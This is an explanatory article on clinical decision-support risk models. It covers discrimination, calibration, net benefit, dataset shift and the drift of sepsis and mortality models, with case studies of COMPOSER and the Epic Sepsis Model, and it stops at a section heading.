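# Keeping clinical decision support models reliable by updating them on new patient data

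## What does a clinical risk model do, and when is it reliable?

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians make decisions by giving them information about an individual patient, such as a risk score or an alert. Much of it now uses a risk model, a formula that turns the patient's recorded data into the probability of an event such as death or sepsis (the body's damaging response to an infection). Developers often build the formula by machine learning on the records of past patients. Patients, treatments and record systems then change while the formula stays the same, so its probabilities can become less accurate. Updating, which means any change to a model that uses new data, is the obvious fix, but it can also make the model worse. To tell whether a model has worsened or an update has helped, a hospital first needs a way to measure how good the model's predictions are.

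### From the bedside to an alert

Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with fever and confusion. A nurse measures his heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and breathing, and sends blood to the laboratory. The results go into the electronic health record, the hospital's database of patient charts. The next step varies between hospitals. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens with COMPOSER, a neural network that went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022.

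Once an hour, a cloud platform sends the man's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines from his record to the network. The network returns a score for his risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If his data differ too much from the training data, it marks the case as indeterminate instead. The platform writes the score back into the record. If the score is above the alert threshold, a warning appears when a nurse opens his chart, along with the measurements that contributed most to the score. The nurse picks a reply: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". The alert helps him only if the nurse passes it on and a doctor orders antibiotics and fluids.

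Nurses chose to notify a doctor for about 55% of COMPOSER's alerts. In the first five months after launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 11.4% projected from earlier trends. Much of that gap depends on the projection, since the actual death rate before launch was 10.3%, and the study had no comparison group from the same months. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

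Sepsis is only one use of these models. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency departments also use them to support triage (sorting arrivals by urgency) and to predict deterioration, hospital admission and the need for intensive care. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 studies of intensive care from before late 2020. Nearly half predicted outcomes such as death, and another third aimed to detect events early, such as infections and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). The inputs were mostly routine data: age, sex, laboratory values and vital signs.

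### How well does the model rank patients?

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through the department and 70 of them develop sepsis. Discrimination is the model's ability to give those 70 higher scores than the other 930. To measure it, pair every patient who has sepsis with every patient who does not, which makes 70 × 930 = 65,100 pairs, and count the pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score:

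AUROC = (pairs in which the patient with the event scores higher) / (all such pairs)

The abbreviation stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which comes to the same number. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC was the measure that the studies in the review by Hong and colleagues reported most often. It has a clear meaning, but no value of it proves a model useful, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out in their guidance on 32 such measures. (*The Lancet Digital Health* published that guidance in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).)

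### What does an alert tell the nurse?

Now fix an alert threshold, and suppose that the alert catches 80% of the patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 15% of the rest.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 56 | 140 | 196 |
| No alert | 14 | 790 | 804 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The 80% is the alert's sensitivity. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone, is 85%. Neither figure answers the nurse's question, which is how likely this patient is to have sepsis now that the alert has fired. The answer is the positive predictive value:

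Positive predictive value = true alerts / all alerts = 56 / 196 ≈ 29%

So about seven alerts in ten are false, even though the alert catches most cases. Real systems perform similarly. COMPOSER's developers set its threshold to reach 80% sensitivity, and earlier work had reported a positive predictive value of 20.1% at that setting, despite an AUROC of about 0.94. For TREWS, another sepsis system, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports a sensitivity of 82%, with clinicians confirming sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The 20.1% and 38% figures come from different patients and were counted differently, so they do not show which system is better.

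Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but misses more patients who have the condition. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* gives an extreme example, a sepsis model with 98% specificity and 26% sensitivity. Among the 1,000 patients above, it would correctly flag about 18 of the 70 with sepsis, miss the other 52, and raise about 19 false alerts.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same model, still with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, alerts correctly for 16 patients and wrongly for 147. Its positive predictive value falls to about 10%.

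### Are the probabilities right?

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk: of the patients whose predicted risk is 20%, about 20% should have the event. The crudest check compares totals. Write p for each patient's predicted probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

O/E ratio = observed events / expected events = (sum of y) / (sum of p)

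If the predicted probabilities for the 1,000 patients add up to 140 and 70 develop sepsis, the ratio of observed to predicted cases is 0.5, and the model's predictions are on average twice the true risk. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk.

Two further measures work on the log-odds of the prediction, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The calibration intercept is the constant α that best fits the outcomes in the equation

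logit(observed risk) = α + logit(p)

An intercept of 0 is ideal, and a positive one means that the predictions are too low. At α = 0.81, for instance, patients with a predicted risk of 10% really have a risk of about 20%. For the calibration slope, the analyst estimates a multiplier β as well:

logit(observed risk) = α + β × logit(p)

A slope of 1 is ideal. When the slope is below 1, predictions are too extreme, too high for the patients at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, a prediction of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a prediction of 10% to a true risk of 25%. These errors can cancel, so the model may still have an O/E ratio near 1. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which shows observed against predicted risk across the whole range, over any single number.

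A model can rank patients well without giving accurate probabilities. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would make the predictions useless, but the order of the patients, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. ADNEX, a model from outside emergency care that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, had a milder version of this problem. Its AUROC was 0.91 in 894 women, yet 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it by adjusting only its output probabilities, the O/E ratio went from 1.23 to 1.00 and the AUROC did not change.

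### Why the threshold needs honest probabilities

A treatment threshold is a statement about harm. Acting on every patient whose risk is 10% or more means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each necessary one; at 5% it is nineteen, and at 40% it is three for every two. In general, the harm of one false alert, measured against the benefit of one true alert, is t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put true and false alerts on one scale:

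Net benefit = (true alerts / N) − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients. For the sepsis alert with a threshold of 10%, the sum is 0.056 − 0.140 × 1/9 ≈ 0.040, as if the alert had correctly flagged 40 of the 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Never alerting scores 0, and treating all 1,000 patients scores about −0.033, so the alert is worth having at this threshold.

If clinicians instead think treatment is justified only at a risk of 30% or more, and the same 196 alerts fire at a predicted risk of 30%, net benefit drops to about −0.004, slightly worse than having no alert. A well-calibrated model could not produce that result, because at least 30% of its alerts would be true, and here only 29% are. A positive predictive value below the threshold is a sign that the predicted risks are too high.

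The harm from miscalibration depends on which patients it moves across the decision threshold. Van Calster and colleagues showed this in 2,000 simulated data sets, where they knew each patient's true risk. They distorted the true probabilities in eight ways without changing the order of the patients. All eight versions had the same AUROC as the true model, 0.746, but their O/E ratios ranged from 0.4 to 2.3. At a 10% threshold, the true model had a net benefit of 0.231, compared with about 0.227 for treating everyone. Five of the eight distorted versions had a lower net benefit than treating everyone, and the worst had 0.096. But the version with the lowest O/E ratio, 0.4, had the same net benefit as the true model, because it made low risks lower and high risks higher without moving anyone across the 10% threshold. Recalibrating ADNEX also barely changed its net benefit at 10%, from 0.443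 to 0.444. It moved about 118 more women above the threshold, roughly 13 with cancer and 105 without. At that threshold, one true positive offsets nine false positives, so the gain and the harm almost cancel.

Hospitals can choose an alert threshold without relying on predicted probabilities by setting it to reach a target sensitivity, as COMPOSER's developers did. But the same sensitivity brings more false alerts per true one where the event is rarer. In the example, 80% sensitivity produces 2.5 false alerts per true one when 70 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and about nine when 20 do. Clinicians who accept the first ratio might well reject the second.

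### Locked and updated models

All these numbers describe a model on one set of patients in one period. A locked model keeps its formula fixed, so the same inputs always give the same probability. Most models in clinical use are locked only because nobody has changed them. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 models that had reached clinical use and found that seven (13%) had been updated since. None of the seven came from emergency medicine, which supplied eleven of the 56, more than any other specialty. Developers had checked calibration for only 32% of the models, so a later check of most of the others would have no baseline for comparison.

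A periodically updated model gets a new version at set times and does not change in between. QRISK, a model of cardiovascular risk, is updated every year. Other models are updated only when an opportunity arises. EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of heart surgery, went about 13 years between its first and second versions. In a continuously updated model, the formula changes as new patients' results arrive, often giving less weight to earlier patients over time. Two patients with identical measurements could therefore receive different risk estimates if one is assessed in March and the other in June.

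COMPOSER fits none of these patterns neatly. Its formula is locked, but the San Diego team checks its sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. Under a plan written in advance, the team will retrain the model, re-estimating its internal weights, if either measure falls too far. The model had not needed retraining by the time of publication. Such arrangements seem uncommon in emergency departments, where Saleem and colleagues list weak monitoring plans among the persistent barriers.

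The main reason to update a model is to correct its errors sooner. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, argue that a hospital may check a model only years after its development, when clinicians have already made wrong decisions based on its probabilities. Building a new model from scratch would fix the probabilities but discard the older data and research, which an update keeps. Continuous updating shortens the delay most, and Jenkins and colleagues favour moving towards it. They acknowledge that health care rarely uses it, partly because there is no settled way to validate a model that changes with every patient, since each version can be tested only on the next patient. They would not use it for some purposes, such as audits that compare hospitals' results, because these must adjust for differences between patients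 in the same way at every hospital, which is impossible with a formula that keeps changing.

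## Why does a model that worked at first get worse?

A locked model's formula stays the same, so if its predictions become less accurate, either the data it receives have changed or patients with the same data now have different outcomes. Researchers call either kind of difference from the training data *dataset shift*. Degradation is a fall in the model's discrimination, calibration or usefulness after it enters use. Hospitals always have some dataset shift, but it does not always cause degradation, and how often it does is less certain than many warnings suggest.

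### What exactly shifts?

Write X for everything the model receives about a patient and Y for the outcome. The training data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome, which splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

A risk model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift by which probability distributions change and which stay fixed.

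In covariate shift, the mix of patients, P(X), changes, but the risk for a given kind of patient, P(Y | X), does not. For example, an emergency department might start to receive more nursing-home residents, while an 85-year-old with a given set of measurements is as likely to have sepsis as before. The model can still get worse because its formula is an approximation that fits best for the kinds of patients common in the training data, so an influx of a formerly rare group can expose errors it always had. A formula that matched the true risk for every kind of patient would stay accurate.

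In label shift, the event becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but patients who have the event look the same as before, as do patients who don't. In concept shift, patients with the same measurements have a different risk than before, for instance because a better treatment now exists.

### What happens when sepsis becomes half as common?

Label shift is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. In the earlier example, 70 of the 1,000 emergency patients had sepsis. Suppose that only 35 in 1,000 now have it, and that the alert still catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 15% of patients without sepsis.

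| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 28 | 145 | 173 |
| No alert | 7 | 820 | 827 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value falls from 29% to about 16% (28 of 173 alerts). Nurses answer nearly as many alerts as before (173, down from 196) for half as many cases. The AUROC does not change, because neither group's scores have changed.

The predicted probabilities become too high. The odds of sepsis across the department fell from 70/930 ≈ 0.075 to 35/965 ≈ 0.036, a factor of 0.48. By Bayes' rule, every patient's true odds shrink by the same factor, so a prediction of 10% now corresponds to a true risk of about 5%, and a prediction of 50% to about 33%. Every patient's true log-odds shift by ln(0.48) ≈ −0.73. If the model was well calibrated before, its calibration intercept is now −0.73 and its slope is still 1. At a 10% threshold, the alert's net benefit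 drops from 0.040 to 0.012.

### Patients, treatments and admissions

A single event in a hospital usually causes more than one kind of shift. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) therefore classify shifts by their cause, which can be a change in technology, in the population and setting, or in people's behaviour. In one of their examples, an urban hospital's patient mix changes when it acquires rural primary care practices. Influenza also changes the mix every winter.

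Treatment changes the risk attached to a diagnosis. The spread of statins, for example, made older models of cardiovascular risk inaccurate. Risk can also change within a few years. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) covers 431,017 inpatient stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Over that period, the death rate for sepsis caused by the COVID-19 virus fell from 33.4% to 14.9%, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis was stable at about 14.5%. Vaccination, treatment and the virus itself all changed, and these figures do not separate their effects. The study did not test a risk model, but a model that kept predicting the early death rate would have ended with an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of about 0.45 for patients with COVID-19 sepsis.

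Admission practice matters most when the model predicts a decision. Some emergency departments, for example, use models at triage to predict which patients the hospital will admit. If the wards are full and doctors start sending home patients they would once have admitted, equally ill patients become less likely to be admitted, and the model overpredicts admissions. Similarly, if a hospital begins to discharge dying patients to hospices earlier, fewer of them die in the hospital, and a model that predicts hospital deaths starts to overpredict, even though patients live no longer than before.

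### Tests and how clinicians order them

Clinicians order tests when they are worried, so the order itself is informative before any result arrives. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, cites research in which the timing of the order was more useful to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. A model that relies on this pattern can get worse when ordering habits change. For example, if a hospital adds a blood test to a standard bundle for every feverish patient, the order no longer signals concern, but the model still treats it as a warning and gives too many patients a high score.

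Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured this dependence on staff habits. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One version used the patients' values and trends, and a richer version also used how often and when staff had taken each measurement. On later patients from the same hospital, the extra information raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. Pike then deleted the last 12 hours of measurements from the records of 43,878 patients in other hospitals, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. Log loss, an error score that penalizes confident wrong predictions most, rose by 0.032 for the richer version and by 0.007 for the simpler one. The deletions were artificial, since staff measure less often for clinical reasons, but they show that a model that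 relies on measurement habits can get worse when those habits change.

Medical tests also change. Older troponin tests, which look for heart damage in a blood sample, were rarely positive except after a heart attack. Newer high-sensitivity versions are also positive in many other conditions, so a model trained on "troponin detected" results from the old tests would misinterpret results from the new ones.

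### A change of record software

The best-documented abrupt failure occurred in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision in 2008. MetaVision stored each measurement under a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that uses item 211 as an input therefore receives no heart rate for patients admitted after the switch.

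In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied how this affected prediction. They trained four types of model to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, using 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a research database of the Boston hospital's records from 2001 to 2012. The public copy hides the real dates to protect patients, so earlier researchers had mixed all the years together before splitting the data into training and test sets. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years, so they could train each model on earlier years and test it on later ones.

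One test imitated a hospital that retrains its model every year on all its earlier data. With the raw item codes as inputs, the largest drop in AUROC from the first test year to a later one ranged from 0.13 for logistic regression to 0.29 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Most of the models did not recover quickly, even with retraining. One neural network designed to handle missing values began to improve after about two years of data from the new system.

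Nestor and colleagues then had experts group the 181 raw items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes became one input. The largest drop in AUROC shrank from 0.29 to 0.06 for the random forest and from 0.13 to 0.01 for logistic regression. The patients were the same in both analyses, so most of the decline came from how the data were coded, not from changes in disease or care. Mixing the years had also hidden the problem. With raw codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on shuffled data but averaged 0.76 over the real future years.

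The Boston case is extreme because nearly every code changed at once. Nestor and colleagues matched the old codes to the new ones after the switch, though hospitals that manage a switch well do this beforehand. But Finlayson and colleagues point out that routine updates to an existing system can also change how it defines a variable, which is much easier to miss than a new system.

### A change in what counts as the outcome

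The definition of the event a model predicts can also change. When the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the coding system for diagnoses, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately shifted by more than 20%. Payment rules have similar effects. After the government's Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new codes and payment groups for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among patients with sepsis fell. This was probably because hospitals began to label milder cases as sepsis. A model trained on the earlier codes would then seem to miss sepsis and overestimate deaths from it, even if patients' illnesses had not changed.

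Changing the definition of a disease can also change a model's measured discrimination. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tested one sepsis model against three definitions in current use. The AUROC was 0.94 with SEP-1, the definition behind a US measure of hospital quality, 0.89 with the international consensus definition Sepsis-3, and 0.85 with ASE, which public health agencies use for surveillance. A hospital that switched from SEP-1 to ASE between two annual checks could record a 0.09 drop in AUROC even if the model's score for each patient had not changed.

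### Calibration usually goes first

If many shifts resemble the halved-sepsis example, models should keep their ranking but lose their calibration. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017), the longest study of kidney-injury models, found this pattern. It used admissions to general wards and intensive care in US veterans' hospitals nationwide. The researchers built seven models on admissions from 2003 and tested each on the following nine years. All seven maintained their discrimination, but their calibration declined because they increasingly overpredicted risk.

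The overprediction closely followed changes in the rate of kidney injury, as expected under label shift. It grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. These differences appeared when the links between the inputs and kidney injury changed, which is concept shift. In a thesis on the same hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found that models of death within 30 days of admission also kept their discrimination but lost calibration as death rates declined. Among those models, one form of logistic regression, which penalizes large weights, drifted about as little as the random forest. The choice of method therefore affects how fast a model drifts, but no method prevented drift.

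Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, also found that calibration worsened more often than discrimination. They screened 4,457 publications and kept 15, a third of them from adult or neonatal intensive care. All 11 studies that measured calibration over time reported that it worsened. Only three of the 12 that measured discrimination reported a fall, and all three used data from the Boston hospital. Two of these were by Nestor's group and concerned the 2008 software change, so much of the evidence that models become worse at ranking patients came from one event in one hospital. Eight of the 15 studies attributed shift to a change in the outcome rate, the most common explanation.

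The figure of 11 out of 11 does not mean that every model drifts. Guo and colleagues included only studies that tested a remedy for shift, and researchers testing a remedy are likely to choose data with a problem to fix. The studies also had no agreed threshold for how much worse a model must perform to count as degraded. With enough patients, a statistical test will detect a drift too small to affect anyone's care.

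### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic changed patient mix, treatment and disease within weeks. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert system from the record-software company Epic Systems, was sending too many alerts. The university paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

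Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in Michigan and three other health systems. They applied the same alert threshold everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did (21%), and five weeks after it the share had reached 23%.

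Part of the jump came from a 35% fall in the number of inpatients, as hospitals had cancelled planned operations. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. The remaining increase came from 410 additional alerts a day, a rise of 43%, which fell on staff who were already under strain. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied at smaller ones.

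In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues call the additional alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off. Wong and colleagues, who share an author with the letter, are more cautious because they did not measure the model's accuracy. Many of the new patients were very ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Some alerts may have picked out patients in real danger but prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection. The alert counts show that the system became a heavier burden within three weeks, but not whether its predictions became less accurate. A hospital does not need proof of lower accuracy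 to switch off an alert because of its burden.

### How often is the damage large enough to matter?

Several recent measurements found little loss of ranking ability over long periods. For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), researchers trained a separate mortality model on each year of data from Hong Kong's public hospitals from 2008 to 2017, then tested all ten on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had the lowest AUROC, 0.852, less than 0.03 below the 2017 model's 0.878. The best model was trained on 2013 data. However, the mortality test used AUROC, which measures ranking, so it could not detect the calibration drift that Davis and colleagues found.

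Evidence from emergency admissions is more mixed. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, from 2016 to 2018, in which four models predicted death in hospital at emergency admission. The models remained effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) describes a triage model that was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and run unchanged on patients from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was slightly higher in the later years (0.875) than in training (0.860). But its average daily error in predicting the beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.4, with most of the increase between 2020 and 2022. The 0.04 figure makes the model look better than it was, because it comes from the training data. Even so, a manager who watched only the AUROC would have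 seen an improvement while the bed forecasts got worse.

Models do not always get much worse over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covered about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. The researchers built separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital, trained them on earlier years, and tested them on each later year up to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly from one year to another. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the specialist centre, but not for kidney injury. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds the researchers considered relevant, and neither hospital had a surge of alerts during the pandemic.

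Two details make these results less reassuring. The researchers left out the specialist centre's records from before 2017, because recorded delirium had risen during a campaign to recognise it better. That was sensible for training, but it removed a known shift from the test. At the community hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the incidence of sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if every patient with sepsis had triggered an alert, at most 14% of patients with alerts could have had sepsis in 2018, and at most 10% in 2021. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably came from longer patient records, which gave the model more observations to respond to.

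Alerts can increase by almost half without a measurable loss of usefulness because, at the hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one true alert is worth about 36 false ones. The 53 additional alerts per 1,000 patients, if all were false, would count the same as missing one or two of about 17 sepsis cases. On a ward that accepts only nine false alerts for each true one, the same 53 would count as missing about six cases. Net benefit leaves out the risk that nurses who see too many false alerts will stop reading them.

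Live systems have done worse. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four of them for 18 to 24 months in one large healthcare organisation, which did not change the models or their thresholds. Two served acute care, one predicting transfer to intensive care within 24 hours and the other predicting sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards.

| System and period | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
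|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration, before launch | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Deterioration, first 6 months | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.18 |
| Deterioration, after 6 months | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.36 |
| Sepsis, before launch | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sepsis, first 6 months | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| Sepsis, after 6 months | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.41 |

Calibration again worsened first. Within six months both models were overpredicting risk, while their AUROC had barely changed. An intercept of −0.41 on its own means that patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a true risk nearer 14%. The other two systems, for outpatient diagnosis and radiology, also drifted, but their calibration changed less. The radiology model lost more discrimination, with its AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.79.

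Changes in event rates cannot explain much of this decline, since the rate of sepsis stayed between 6.4% and 7.0% and the rate of transfers between 8.7% and 9.1%. Kopanitsa found that the calibration slope fell most in periods when more inputs, such as recent vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' notes, were missing or late. Changes in patients' age, sex and other characteristics had almost no association with the fall in slope. These findings are correlations in four systems. Some of the early fall may also come from switching from clean historical data to a live feed, and clinicians who acted on the alerts may have prevented some of the predicted events, which would also complicate retraining. But the decline continued after the sixth month, when the effect of the launch should have passed.

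The German and live results may conflict less than they seem. The German researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, from a complete record, so late laboratory results could not harm the predictions. Kopanitsa used only the data that each system had when it made a prediction. If late and missing data are a main cause of degradation, studies of completed records will tend to miss that degradation. Not every live system degrades quickly, though. COMPOSER needed no retraining during its five-month study.

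## Does a model that works at one hospital work at another?

A model that moves to a new hospital faces dataset shift from the first day. The patients, the record system, the staff's testing habits and sometimes the definition of the outcome differ from those behind the training data. The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, the alert system that the University of Michigan paused in spring 2020. Researchers have tested two versions at more than a dozen sites, and the measured accuracy has ranged from no better than chance to very good. This range comes partly from real differences between hospitals and partly from how the researchers scored the model.

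### Version 1 in Michigan

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own institution from 2018 and 2019, and reported an AUROC of 0.63 in 2021.

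Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that alerts at that threshold had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, including 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Doctors gave timely antibiotics in all but 183 of those 843. The model triggered alerts in about 38 hospitalizations for each one in which an alert might have sped up treatment.

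Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, and the score jumps at 12:15, counting that score as a prediction credits the model with what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the public health agencies, and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was based on a definition of sepsis that matters less to hospitals and patients, but he did not call it wrong.

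A second Michigan study applied a stricter test. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that version 1 could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. The AUROC was 0.62 for all scores before sepsis onset and 0.47 for only the scores before treatment. An AUROC of 0.47 means that patients who later developed sepsis tended to score slightly lower than the others.

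Epic objected to the 2021 study, saying that Michigan's threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and that the researchers had left out the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would have missed more than 67% of the cases, and it would not have raised the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. That study measured outcomes, which an AUROC does not, but the association does not show that the alerts caused the reduction.

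### Sicker patients are harder to rank

Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model performed differently across nine hospitals in one network, according to a study of more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and mid-2022 that Malcom describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals, according to figures that Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained from the researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The model tended to do worse where sepsis was more common. About 12% of encounters involved sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, compared with between 4% and 5% at the two with the highest. The pattern is loose, since one hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% reached 0.70 and another with 6.5% reached only 0.60. The model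 also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

A higher rate of sepsis does not lower the AUROC by itself, as the halved-sepsis example showed. What changes is who the other patients are. Suppose that 60% of an emergency department's patients without sepsis have sprains, rashes and other minor problems, and that the model scores a patient with sepsis above them in 98% of pairs. The other 40% are seriously ill with something else, and against them it succeeds in 70% of pairs. The AUROC is then

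0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.70 ≈ 0.87

In intensive care nobody has a sprain. Every pair is of the harder kind, and the same model has an AUROC of 0.70.

A sepsis model's accuracy can vary between departments of the same health system. Mass General Brigham, which runs nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained a copy of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on its own patients and ran it on 198,494 later encounters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that its AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The inputs are also less informative for very ill patients. In the hospital studied in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant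 association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 38% in intensive care. This contrast may overstate the difference, because significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the association. Even so, a hospital that buys a sepsis model for intensive care should give little weight to an AUROC from an emergency department.

### The pooled figure and Epic's reply

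Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found an AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, well below Epic's range. Only three of the 22 studies concern sepsis, and all three tested version 1. They cover 11 sites, nine from the networked hospitals above and two from the Michigan studies. The average therefore describes only two hospital groups, and with site results as far apart as 0.54 and 0.72, it is a poor guide to how the model will perform at another hospital. Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive-care transfer or death among ward patients, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own data, though single sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

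In a reply quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the studies mostly tested first-generation models, that customers can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that the advice to validate locally matches the company's guidance. The sepsis studies did mostly test version 1, but that version was still in use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, more than 100 organizations used version 1 in August 2025 and 95 used version 2.

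### Version 2 at four health systems

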